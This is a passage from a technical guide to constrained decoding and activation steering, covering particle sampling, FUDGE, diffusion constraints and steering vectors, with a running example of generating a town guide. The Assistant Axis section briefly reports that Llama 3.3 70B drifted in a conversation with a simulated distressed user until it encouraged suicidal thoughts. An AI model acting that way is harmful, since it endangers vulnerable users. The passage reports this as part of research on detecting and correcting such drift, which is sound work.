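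Much of the extra length comes directly from blocking the end token, which a schema that requires 50 sections would also do. GLoBo's idea of waiting for a pause is more useful for the guide. A publisher who runs the model on its own hardware could raise the score of the closing quotation mark at the first sentence end after 175 words. Most sections would then end on a complete sentence before the 200-word limit cuts them off.

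## Choosing tokens by their chance of meeting a later requirement

A mask can reject a token only if that token makes a valid text impossible, and for many requirements no token does that until the text is almost finished. If section 35 of the town guide must name route 12, for example, no opening word breaks the rule. Other methods estimate how likely each possible next token is to lead to a text that complies, and favour the likelier ones.

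### The exact rule

Let $C$ be the event that the finished text meets the constraint. The ideal output comes from the model's own distribution, conditioned on $C$:

$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ meets the constraint}]}{Z}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for texts that comply and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the probability that an ordinary output complies. Compliant texts keep their relative probabilities, so the writing changes no more than the constraint requires.

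Rejection sampling draws from this distribution exactly. The model writes complete outputs until one passes, which takes $1/Z$ attempts on average. Suppose each section of the guide complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Only about one guide in 194 would comply throughout. Redrawing each faulty section before going on would take about 56 section drafts in total. Even short texts can take many attempts if compliance is rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, deliberately chose a rare target, highly toxic children's stories, and rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the generated stories, about one in 1,700.

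Software can also aim for the same distribution one token at a time. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, derive the rule for each step:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(C \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(C \mid x_{<t})}$$

The rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished text complies if the model writes that token. Dividing by $P(C \mid x_{<t})$ makes the results add up to one. Suppose token A would open section 35 with the history of the museum, and token B with directions from the station:

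| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the section will name route 12 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Share after rescaling | 31% | 69% |

A mask allows both tokens, because either can lead to a section that names the route, so it leaves A at 80%. It treats every chance above zero as if it were 1. A mask also allows the token "you", because it could become "young". Under the exact rule, "you" would keep only the small probability that the model would go on to write "young".

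Calculating the chance of compliance is the hard part, because it depends on every possible continuation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible two-token continuations, so practical methods have to estimate this chance.

### Estimating the chance of compliance

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained small separate networks to make the prediction. They took texts whose outcome was known, cut each one off at many points, and trained a network to predict the outcome of the whole text from its beginning. During generation, the software takes the model's 200 most likely tokens, multiplies each one's probability by the network's prediction for it, and ignores all other tokens.

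One test of FUDGE gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to rhyme, follow the metre and end a sentence. GPT-2 never met all three requirements on its own. A version fine-tuned for the task met them 21% of the time, and GPT-2 with FUDGE met them 44% of the time. The test was a narrow measure of verse, since the checking program passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In one example, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, GPT-2 with FUDGE wrote "pretty", which filled two more and let "clear" fall on the tenth.

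FUDGE lowered the text's grammaticality score from 0.52 to 0.44. It also cannot guarantee compliance, because the predictor can be wrong and the best token may not be among the 200 considered. Yang and Klein point out that a strict word-by-word rule could enforce metre and rhyme perfectly. Prediction is more useful for qualities such as formality, which no single word determines.

Two other early methods, PPLM (2019) and GeDi (2020), use predictors differently. PPLM adjusts the model's internal state to raise a predictor's score for the desired attribute. It never succeeded on the couplets, possibly because its predictors worked from the network's last layer, where metre and rhyme were hard to detect. GeDi takes its predictions from a second language model trained to write text with that attribute.

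Simulation avoids training a predictor. The model finishes the text several times from each candidate token, and a program counts how often the result complies. But with 200 candidates, ten continuations each and an average of 125 tokens left in the section, choosing one token would require generating 250,000 others. The estimate for each candidate would still be rough, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points when the true chance is 10%.

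Ahmed and colleagues reduce the work by using a smaller model to help draw one approximate continuation per candidate token. A classifier scores that continuation. They then estimate the scores of similar continuations from the classifier's gradient, which measures how the score would change with small changes to the text. Outputs met requirements on toxicity, sentiment and topic with a probability above 95%. The method needs a classifier with a gradient, so it could not use a program that searches for a bus route.

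In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an output will meet a later requirement by training a simpler model, called a hidden Markov model, to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves among a fixed set of states and produces a token from each, so a program can add up the probabilities of all its continuations. By combining this model with the state machine for a grammar, the program can calculate the exact chance that the hidden Markov model will reach a valid ending within a set number of tokens. The result is an approximation of the language model's own chance.

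Dang and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation and only blocks tokens that would leave the text unable to finish within the length limit. An ordinary mask can allow such tokens. With a limit of 128 tokens, about 95% of JSON function calls were valid under an ordinary mask, and all were valid under the stricter one. The ordinary mask slowed generation by 8% and the stricter one by 10%. The hidden Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on its size.

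A twist function is another kind of learned score for unfinished texts. For a yes-or-no constraint, the best possible twist is the chance that the finished text will comply. Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a twist by raising the scores of beginnings taken from compliant texts and lowering the scores of beginnings that the current twist scores too highly. This works poorly if compliant texts are so rare that there are few to learn from.

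Kim and colleagues respond by training the language model on outputs produced with the current twist, which makes compliant texts more common, and then training a new twist. They tested this on a story model with 33 million parameters. The divergence between the target distribution and the one actually sampled from fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round, and a second round lowered it only to 7.02.

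### Keeping several drafts

A single draft can't recover from a bad choice that a poor estimate has caused. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore keeps several partial outputs, called particles, and gives each a weight. Loula and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. **Extend:** draw the next token for every particle, under a mask if there is one.
2. **Weight:** raise or lower each particle's weight according to how its prospects have changed.
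3. **Resample:** draw a new set of particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then make all the weights equal.

Suppose the program starts section 35 with ten particles, of which eight draw A and two draw B. If it weights each particle by its chance of compliance, the A particles have a total weight of $8 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ and the B particles have $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. B therefore has $1.8/2.6 = 69\%$ of the weight, the same share as under the exact rule. After resampling, on average, about seven particles continue from B and three from A.

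The match is exact only because eight and two are the expected numbers. If nine particles draw A and one draws B, A and B each get half the total weight. In 11% of runs, no particle draws B ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), and weighting cannot recover it. Using more particles reduces both problems.

Each round of resampling discards some drafts and duplicates others, so programs usually wait until the weights have become very uneven. The effective sample size measures this:

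$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten equally weighted particles have an effective sample size of 10, while the eight A and two B particles have one of about 4. Loula and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as a third of the number of particles, or about 3.3 here, so they would not resample yet.

In practice, nobody knows the 10% and 90% in advance. Their program instead updates each weight from quantities it can calculate:

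$$w_t = w_{t-1}\;\alpha_t\;\frac{\Phi(x_{\leq t})}{\Phi(x_{<t})}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$, and $\Phi$ is a score from a slower check, such as a program that tests the text so far. Weighting particles by the feasible mass corrects the distortion that masks cause. In Alpay and Senturk's example with two valid texts, "a" and "ba", a particle that writes "a" gets a weight of 0.1 and one that writes "ba" gets 0.01. These weights reduce the share of "ba" from 40% under the mask to the correct 6%.

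A very low feasible mass indicates a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ban on words longer than five letters. A model can write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has to end the word there. The model gives almost no probability to ending it, so the particle's weight drops sharply.

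### Tests on code, queries and molecules

Loula and colleagues used ten particles on four tasks. Llama 3 70B wrote the data-science code, and Llama 3.1 8B did the rest. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure how closely a molecule resembles a drug:

| Task | Slower check on the unfinished output | Model alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planner's goal in formal code | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the goal | 0.063 | 0.419 |
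| Designing molecules | Test whether the partial molecule is chemically valid | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | Run the complete statements on a test case | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Check that each column belongs to the right table | 0.531 | 0.620 |

Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed. The slower checks brought large gains on every task except database queries, where the gain was small. Resampling also helped on every task except queries. Correcting the weights for the mask's distortion helped less, and in some comparisons made no difference. Much of the improvement therefore comes from checking unfinished output, which a publisher could also do with a simpler method.

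The timing of the checks also matters. On three tasks, the full method did at least as well as a version that used ten times as many particles but no resampling. When generating code, the program extended each particle by a whole line before checking it, because a partial line is hard to test.

The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, which would add up to nine minutes over an 18,000-token guide. This doesn't include running the model on ten particles, although a graphics processor can handle them in parallel.

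### Checking fewer tokens

A mask is quick to compute for a grammar but slow for an arbitrary program that can only accept or reject a text. Lipkin and colleagues avoid checking the whole vocabulary:

1. Draw a token from the model's distribution and check it.
2. If the token is invalid, remove it and draw again from the rest, until a valid token appears. This token becomes the next one in the text.
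3. Keep drawing in the same way until a second valid token appears, which may be the same one. This token only helps to estimate the feasible mass.

The chosen token has the same distribution as under a full mask. If $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds, the estimate of the feasible mass is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

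Suppose the first draw is an invalid token whose probability is 0.4, and the next two draws are valid. The estimate is $(1-0.4)/2 = 0.3$. One estimate can be far from the true value, but the average of many estimates is correct, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo. The procedure typically checks only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it was about 50 times as fast as checking the whole vocabulary, with similar accuracy.

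The table compares Llama 3.1 8B on its own, with this way of rejecting invalid tokens, and with five weighted particles. The last column gives the average time per task for the three versions:

| Task | Alone | Valid tokens only | Five particles | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 0.8 / 1.1 / 5.3 |
| JSON that follows a schema | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 10.5 |
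| Planner's goal | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 | 1.1 / 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.4 |

Particles made no difference for molecules and pattern matching, where the check accepts a partial output only if it can still be completed validly. They helped on the other three tasks, where the check can accept a token that leaves no valid way to finish. A compiled grammar is the better tool for the guide's JSON, since almost 10% of the JSON outputs here still failed.

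Better predictions can also reduce the number of particles needed. On function calls, Dang and colleagues reached 70.5% accuracy with four particles and their largest hidden Markov model, compared with 69.7% with sixteen particles and an ordinary mask. But that model made generating each token about ten times slower, so using fewer particles didn't necessarily save time. On database queries, the predictions lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% with one particle but raised it from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight.

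### Requirements in ordinary prose

The evidence closest to the bus-route rule comes from language teaching. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) had small models write a tutor's next message in a conversation. Each message had to contain a particular grammatical construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". After every step, a quick check looked for signs of the construction, such as the word "enjoy". A stricter check analysed the grammar of the finished message.

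Given a detailed prompt, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model included the construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. When the message was limited to a vocabulary of about 3,400 elementary words, the model scored 85% with four particles and 94% with eight. With this added restriction, the model needed about twice as many particles to reach a similar score.

A second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and required up to six constructions in one message. The comparison with FUDGE comes from an earlier study by Glandorf and colleagues, whose texts McCurdy and colleagues scored again with their own judge model. The figures are the percentage of required constructions that appeared:

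| Method | One construction | Three | Six | Average over all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 81.6 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| 1 particle | 63.1 | 48.0 | 38.2 | 49.2 |
| 8 particles | 82.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| 32 particles | 86.6 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

FUDGE needed a trained predictor for each construction, while the particle method needed only short checking programs, which GPT-5.4 wrote and the researchers partly repaired. Messages written with 32 particles scored 3.03 for richness of content, compared with 4.27 for FUDGE's. Messages written with a single particle scored only 3.11, so the extra particles accounted for little of the gap.

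A stronger model may make this method unnecessary. In a third experiment, with 1,218 constructions, GPT-5.4 with only a prompt included 95.4% of the easiest and 95.8% of the hardest, compared with 88.7% and 74.6% for Llama with 16 particles. The method is also slow. In the first experiment, Llama with 32 particles wrote only 60 words per minute, and at that speed the town guide would take more than two hours.

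### Revising every position at once

Particles still write from left to right. Diffusion models revise many positions at each step, so software can enforce a requirement on the whole text while it is still changing. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, add a correction after each step. If the model proposes token probabilities $x'$ for all positions, the correction looks for the closest probabilities $y$ whose most likely text complies:

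$$\min_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x' \,\|\, y) \quad \text{such that the most likely text under } y \text{ meets the constraint}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For most constraints, the software penalizes violations and increases the penalty until they disappear. The model then continues from the corrected probabilities, so it can adapt the rest of the text to the change.

In one test, models had to write sentences with a given word in a given position, such as "mankind" third from the end. This is hard for a model that writes from left to right, because it has to place the word before it has written the end of the sentence. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 failed 93.6% of the time even after training on such instructions. The diffusion model failed 97.5% of the time without the correction and never with it. A judge model rated the corrected sentences as more coherent, at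 65.1 compared with 34.8.

The method also kept all outputs within set toxicity limits, as measured by a classifier. With a medium limit, FUDGE lowered GPT-2's violations only from 21.6% to about 19.6%. PPLM lowered them to 8.4% but cut the coherence score by more than half. The diffusion model never exceeded the limit, but its coherence score was about 20, compared with 43 for unmodified GPT-2.

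A strict constraint can also reduce the number of valid outputs. Under the tightest limit on how hard a molecule may be to synthesise, the corrected model produced 353 valid molecules, while the uncorrected one produced 895. All the diffusion models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and they generated sentences, short passages or molecules rather than documents with many sections.

### Particles over thousands of tokens

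The evidence for all these methods comes mainly from short or formal outputs, partly because a program can test an unfinished query or molecule. Judging from half a section whether the finished section will suit its readers is much harder. Short outputs also let researchers compare a method with rejection sampling, which becomes impractical as $Z$ shrinks. Dang and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens, and McCurdy and colleagues tested single messages.

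Theory suggests that longer outputs need more particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a limit on the error of sequential Monte Carlo with $N$ particles and $H$ steps:

$$\text{error} \leq H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}$$

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the method and the target distribution give to any event. $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the chance of compliance, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. If both stay the same, $N$ must grow with the square of $H$ to keep the limit on the error constant. Going from 128 tokens to 18,000 would take about 20,000 times as many particles.

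That is enough to guarantee accuracy in the worst case, and fewer may work in practice. But Golowich and colleagues also prove that with imperfect predictions, every method that selects particles without looking ahead needs more of them as the text grows. Standard sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ even with perfect predictions, about 12 times as many for the guide as for 128 tokens. A variant in which each particle redraws its own rejected tokens needs only one particle when predictions are perfect.

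Most publishers, however, don't need to match the target distribution. On most problems in the MATH500 benchmark, sampling with particles gave correct answers at least as often as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions. But sampling that matched the target less closely often had more correct answers, perhaps because stricter scoring removed bad solutions along with some unusual good ones.

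Repeated resampling also makes the drafts more alike. Suppose a program keeps ten drafts of the guide and resamples after every section. Even with equal weights, all ten will descend from a single earlier draft after 17 or 18 rounds on average, and uneven weights shorten this. By section 35, the drafts will probably share the same first 15 or so sections. If section 3 contains a wrong date that the checks missed, every draft will contain it. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the program proposes changes to individual drafts after resampling and accepts each change with a calculated probability. But changing section 3 after section 35 is written could contradict the 32 sections in between.

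For the guide, it is simpler to make each section a separate task and keep the first draft that passes its checks. If the model names the route in 26% of drafts, as in the example with A and B, this takes about four drafts on average. It doesn't require access to token probabilities, and the program doesn't have to keep ten versions of the whole guide.

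## Steering the model's internal activations

Masks and particles act on token probabilities the model has already calculated. Activation steering changes the hidden state while the network is still processing it, which changes the probabilities the model then calculates. A publisher could use it, for example, to keep the whole town guide in a formal tone.

### Computing and adding a vector

In its usual form, steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer:

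$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the current token, $v$ is a vector of length 1 that represents the desired quality, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the quality. The later layers use $h'$ instead of $h$.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed such vectors for individual instructions. They gave a model pairs of requests that differed only in the instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a demand for JSON. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over $N$ pairs:

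$$v = \frac{d}{\|d\|}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i\right)$$

where $h_i^+$ is the hidden state with the instruction and $h_i$ the one without. Averaging over many topics leaves mainly what the instruction adds. The JSON vector, for instance, raised the scores of tokens such as `[{` and `json`.

For format instructions, they set the strength separately at each token:

$$\alpha = \bar{z} - h \cdot v$$

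The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the hidden state already points along the vector, and $\bar{z}$ is its average over prompts that contain the instruction. With made-up numbers, if the average is 8 and the current token's value is 3, the software adds 5. The researchers steered every token, partly because earlier work had shown that models drift from their instructions.

Stolfo and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 163 IFEval prompts with instructions about format or language. When they removed the written instruction, about 10% of answers still met it by chance, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction in place, the models already complied in 60% to 90% of cases, and steering noticeably improved compliance in only two of the four. The researchers also report that steering helped models keep to length limits such as "at most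 three sentences". For these limits they tried a range of steering strengths, because length is a matter of degree.

Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, often with a recognisable meaning, which can serve as $v$.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compares steering with sparse autoencoder features to steering with averaged activation differences on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For lower-case text, the averaged difference gave 95.6% compliance and the two best features gave 91.1% and 92.2%, while the written instruction alone gave 80.0%. For JSON, the averaged difference reached 97.6%, but the best feature reached only 43.9%, less than adding the word "JSON" to the prompt (67.1%).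 Another feature that also had a JSON-related label never produced valid JSON, so a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect when it is added to the model's activations.

### Which instructions suit a vector

A fixed vector pushes each token in the same direction, so it suits qualities that the whole text should have, such as its language, tone or character. It can also influence grammar. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2025) steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters towards particular verb forms. When the models wrote sentences freely, they produced the intended tense 94% and 96% of the time, but the intended aspect (such as "is driving" rather than "drives") only 66% and 51% of the time. When they had to repeat or transform a given sentence, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%. Badly chosen steering settings changed the topic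 or produced broken sentences.

Steering is a poor fit for the instruction to mention bus route 12 in section 35. A steering vector contains nothing about section numbers, so software would have to switch it on at the right place. Even then, a vector for public transport might produce a paragraph about buses that doesn't mention route 12. Stolfo and colleagues steered models to include particular words, so a vector for "route 12" may be possible. But software that can detect section 35 could just as easily add a reminder to the prompt.

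Steering is too imprecise for other requirements in the guide. A vector can make sections shorter, but it can't hold them to 200 words. It might make "you" less common without eliminating it, and masking invalid tokens is a more reliable way to keep the JSON valid.

### Keeping a character over a conversation

Steering is better suited to character, which can drift in long conversations just as adherence to a system prompt can. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as starting from a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure then collects the model's activations with and without the trait and subtracts one average from the other to get the persona vector. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait. Software can also track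 $h \cdot v$, the dot product of the activation $h$ and the persona vector $v$, from turn to turn to detect when the trait becomes stronger, without changing the activations. A later study built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard personality model, and combined them to control several traits at once.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from all others. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

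1. Have each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts and 240 questions per role. This gives 1,200 answers for each role.
2. Use a judge model to discard answers in which the model did not take on the role.
3. Average the hidden states over the remaining answers for each role.
4. Subtract the average of the fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers.

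The result, the Assistant Axis, closely matched the main dimension along which the roles differed. This dimension was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary assistant was almost at one end of it, near roles such as reviewer and consultant and far from bards and ghosts.

The models stayed near the assistant's end in conversations about coding and practical questions, but moved away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on how they work. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

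To prevent this, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which acts only when the hidden state leaves its normal range. If $v$ points towards the assistant and $\tau$ is the lower limit of that range, the correction is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

With a lower limit of 4, a hidden state at 6 is unchanged, and one at 1 moves up to 4. This capping reportedly reduced harmful and bizarre answers without reducing the models' capabilities.

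The axis measures distance from the default assistant, so it would be unsuited to keeping a chatbot in an assigned role. If the publisher wanted a grumpy ferryman to narrate the guide, capping would pull the model out of character, and a persona vector for grumpiness would work better. Neither kind of vector tracks instructions in general. In ordinary chat answers, the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states, so a model can stay in character and still forget a bus route.

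### What steering every token costs

A push at every token also moves the tokens that were already on target, and it takes the hidden state away from the values the later layers learned to process. Xie found that constant steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature could make a model repeat a single word. His remedy for maths problems was to let the strength decay with each token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

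With $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the push falls to an eighth of its initial strength at the second token and a thousandth at the tenth.

The damage can also build up over a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. A fixed push restored both qualities. But in the 40 conversations about emotional problems, coherence declined over ten turns, and the fixed push produced more repetition than either of two selective methods.

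The selective methods leave a token alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary $m$. One of them reflects the others across it:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - h \cdot v)\,v \qquad \text{if } h \cdot v < m$$

With $m = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at $-1$ moves to 5, while one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1. With this method, the model stayed coherent and repeated the least text.

### Steering a fixed share of tokens

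Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the share of tokens that software may steer and ask which ones it should choose. Their method, CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering), works like a thermostat with a short memory. At each token it calculates

$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{h_t \cdot u - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t$$

$$\bar{e}_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

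$$p_t = \text{clip}\left(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t;\; 0, 1\right)$$

The vector $u$ points towards the desired behaviour, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the usual mean and spread of $h_t \cdot u$. The score $\hat{s}_t$ measures how well the current token fits the target, and $e_t$ measures how far it falls short of the desired level $s^*$. The running average $\bar{e}_t$ covers roughly the last $1/\beta$ tokens. CLABS then steers the token with probability $p_t$, which the clip function keeps between 0 and 1.

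The paper uses $s^* = 0.75$, $\kappa_p = 1$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and adjusts $p_0$ until the method steers the intended share of tokens. With an invented $p_0$ of $-0.4$ and invented scores, five tokens would go as follows:

| Token | Score $\hat{s}_t$ | Shortfall $e_t$ | Running average $\bar{e}_t$ | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 40% |
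| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 41% |

If the score stayed at 0, the chance would level off at 50%. The current token matters much more than the memory, which adds at most 15 percentage points here. The paper's own comparison supports this. When each version steered half the tokens, choosing tokens at random lowered toxicity by 0.12, reacting only to the current token lowered it by 0.21, and the full method lowered it by 0.24.

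In their main tests, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language or towards fear or sadness. CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the emotional shift that came from steering all of them. They also checked whether the models still answered ordinary questions well. The table shows how often two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred Gemma's steered answer to its unsteered one. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, was 23.0 without steering.

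| Method | Less toxicity: preferred | Perplexity | More fear: preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 42% / 46% | 23.5 | 50% / 48% | 24.1 |
| Every token | 43% / 45% | 41.2 | 38% / 40% | 48.6 |
| Half the tokens, at random | 50% / 52% | 30.2 | 41% / 45% | 33.1 |
| Half the tokens, CLABS | 56% / 56% | 23.9 | 45% / 46% | 25.4 |

CLABS preserved fluency far better than steering every token. A simpler method, which has no memory and steers the tokens that fit the target least, did about as well with the judges (57% / 56% for toxicity and 47% / 47% for fear).

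The comparison with prompting is less clear. Prompting gave better answers than CLABS when the target was fear, and it also did slightly better for sadness on Llama when CLABS steered half the tokens. For toxicity, CLABS did much better, but both models were base models. Base models have learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so a prompt is less likely to work on them than on a chat assistant. The answers were also at most 256 tokens long, about the length of one section of the guide.

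### One early push or many

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes Prefix Steering, a method that steers only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the first four of the answer. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or as plain text. Steering only these tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' other abilities. It also influenced the format of the final maths answer, even though that answer came after a stretch of reasoning.

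A single push generally has to be stronger than a repeated one. Zhu and Zhu estimate the strength $\beta$ at which steering one token $j$ has the same effect on an attention calculation as steering a set of tokens $S$ with strength $\lambda$:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. If 128 tokens receive equal attention and $\lambda = 0.1$, the single push needs a strength of 12.8. The formula holds only approximately, and for one attention calculation with everything else unchanged.

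Steering an early token can affect later output in two ways. The model stores its results for earlier tokens, so later tokens can attend to the altered hidden state. Steering can also change the first words of the output, which the model then continues from. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused the request. The experiments don't show which effect matters more.

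Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, instead repeats the push at paragraph breaks. The aim is to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 models, which often interrupt a correct solution with "Wait" and check it again. Vitenko trained one model to describe hidden states in words and another to turn descriptions back into hidden states. At 35 points where a check was about to begin, he edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The average difference between the edited and original versions, after conversion back, became the vector $N$. At each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, the software applies

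$$h' = h + \alpha \|h\| N$$

so that with $\alpha = 1$ the push is as long as the hidden state itself.

The effect of an earlier version of the vector showed no sign of fading in a test on 120 questions. Among the 31st to 50th paragraphs of unsteered answers, 46.8% began with an expression of doubt, compared with none in steered answers. Steered answers were shorter, so fewer of them reached those paragraphs. The count also covers only English expressions, and on hard problems the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers.

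The absence of fading shows that the 40th push still works, but not that the first push still has an effect. To test whether pushes have a lasting effect, Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the pushes. The pushes strongly changed the probability of the token immediately after each break, but they changed the probability of 99.1% of all other tokens by less than 20%. In this setting, then, the altered hidden states had little lasting influence of their own, and any longer effect must have come mainly from the words the model wrote. That favours the second explanation for Prefix Steering, although the models, vectors and tasks differ.

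The papers disagree about how long to keep steering, partly because their tasks involve different kinds of choice. A model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses a request, whereas a reasoning model chooses again at each paragraph whether to check its work. An emotional tone can weaken in any sentence, which is a reason for CLABS to keep measuring it. Vitenko did not test steering only once, early in the output, and Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer outputs, so neither result refutes the other.

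The start of each section would be a natural place to steer the model toward the guide's formal tone. The publisher could compare this with steering only once, at the start of the guide, by checking whether sections 41 to 50 are still as formal as the first ten.

### Whether a prompt does the job

The main objection to steering is that a written instruction often works as well or better. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that simple baselines, including prompts, outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. This shows that poor feature selection explained much of the weakness, but it doesn't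 settle how sparse autoencoders compare with prompts.

In later work, prompting has had mixed but often good results. On all 1,319 questions of the GSM8K maths test, VERS saved 45.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking the model to solve problems concisely saved 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 322 questions that the model had not reliably solved before, accuracy was 2.8 points lower with VERS than with the prompt. Zhu and Zhu found that prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. They suggest that models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, and that this habit is hard to override with a prompt.

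Steering also helps when the prompt causes the unwanted behavior. Herbster and colleagues used it to restore a model's honesty under a system prompt that instructed it to be dishonest. They attribute many earlier failures of steering to unsuitable training examples or a badly chosen layer. A publisher who writes the prompt doesn't have a prompt that works against them, and could reserve steering for a habit that recurs despite clear instructions.

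Steering requires access to the hidden states, so the publisher would need to run an open-weight model on its own hardware. It would also need example texts and trial runs to choose the vector, layer and strength. If the open-weight model follows the guide's other rules less well than the best closed model, a steadier tone may not make up for that.

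## Training models to keep instructions in answers and in reasoning

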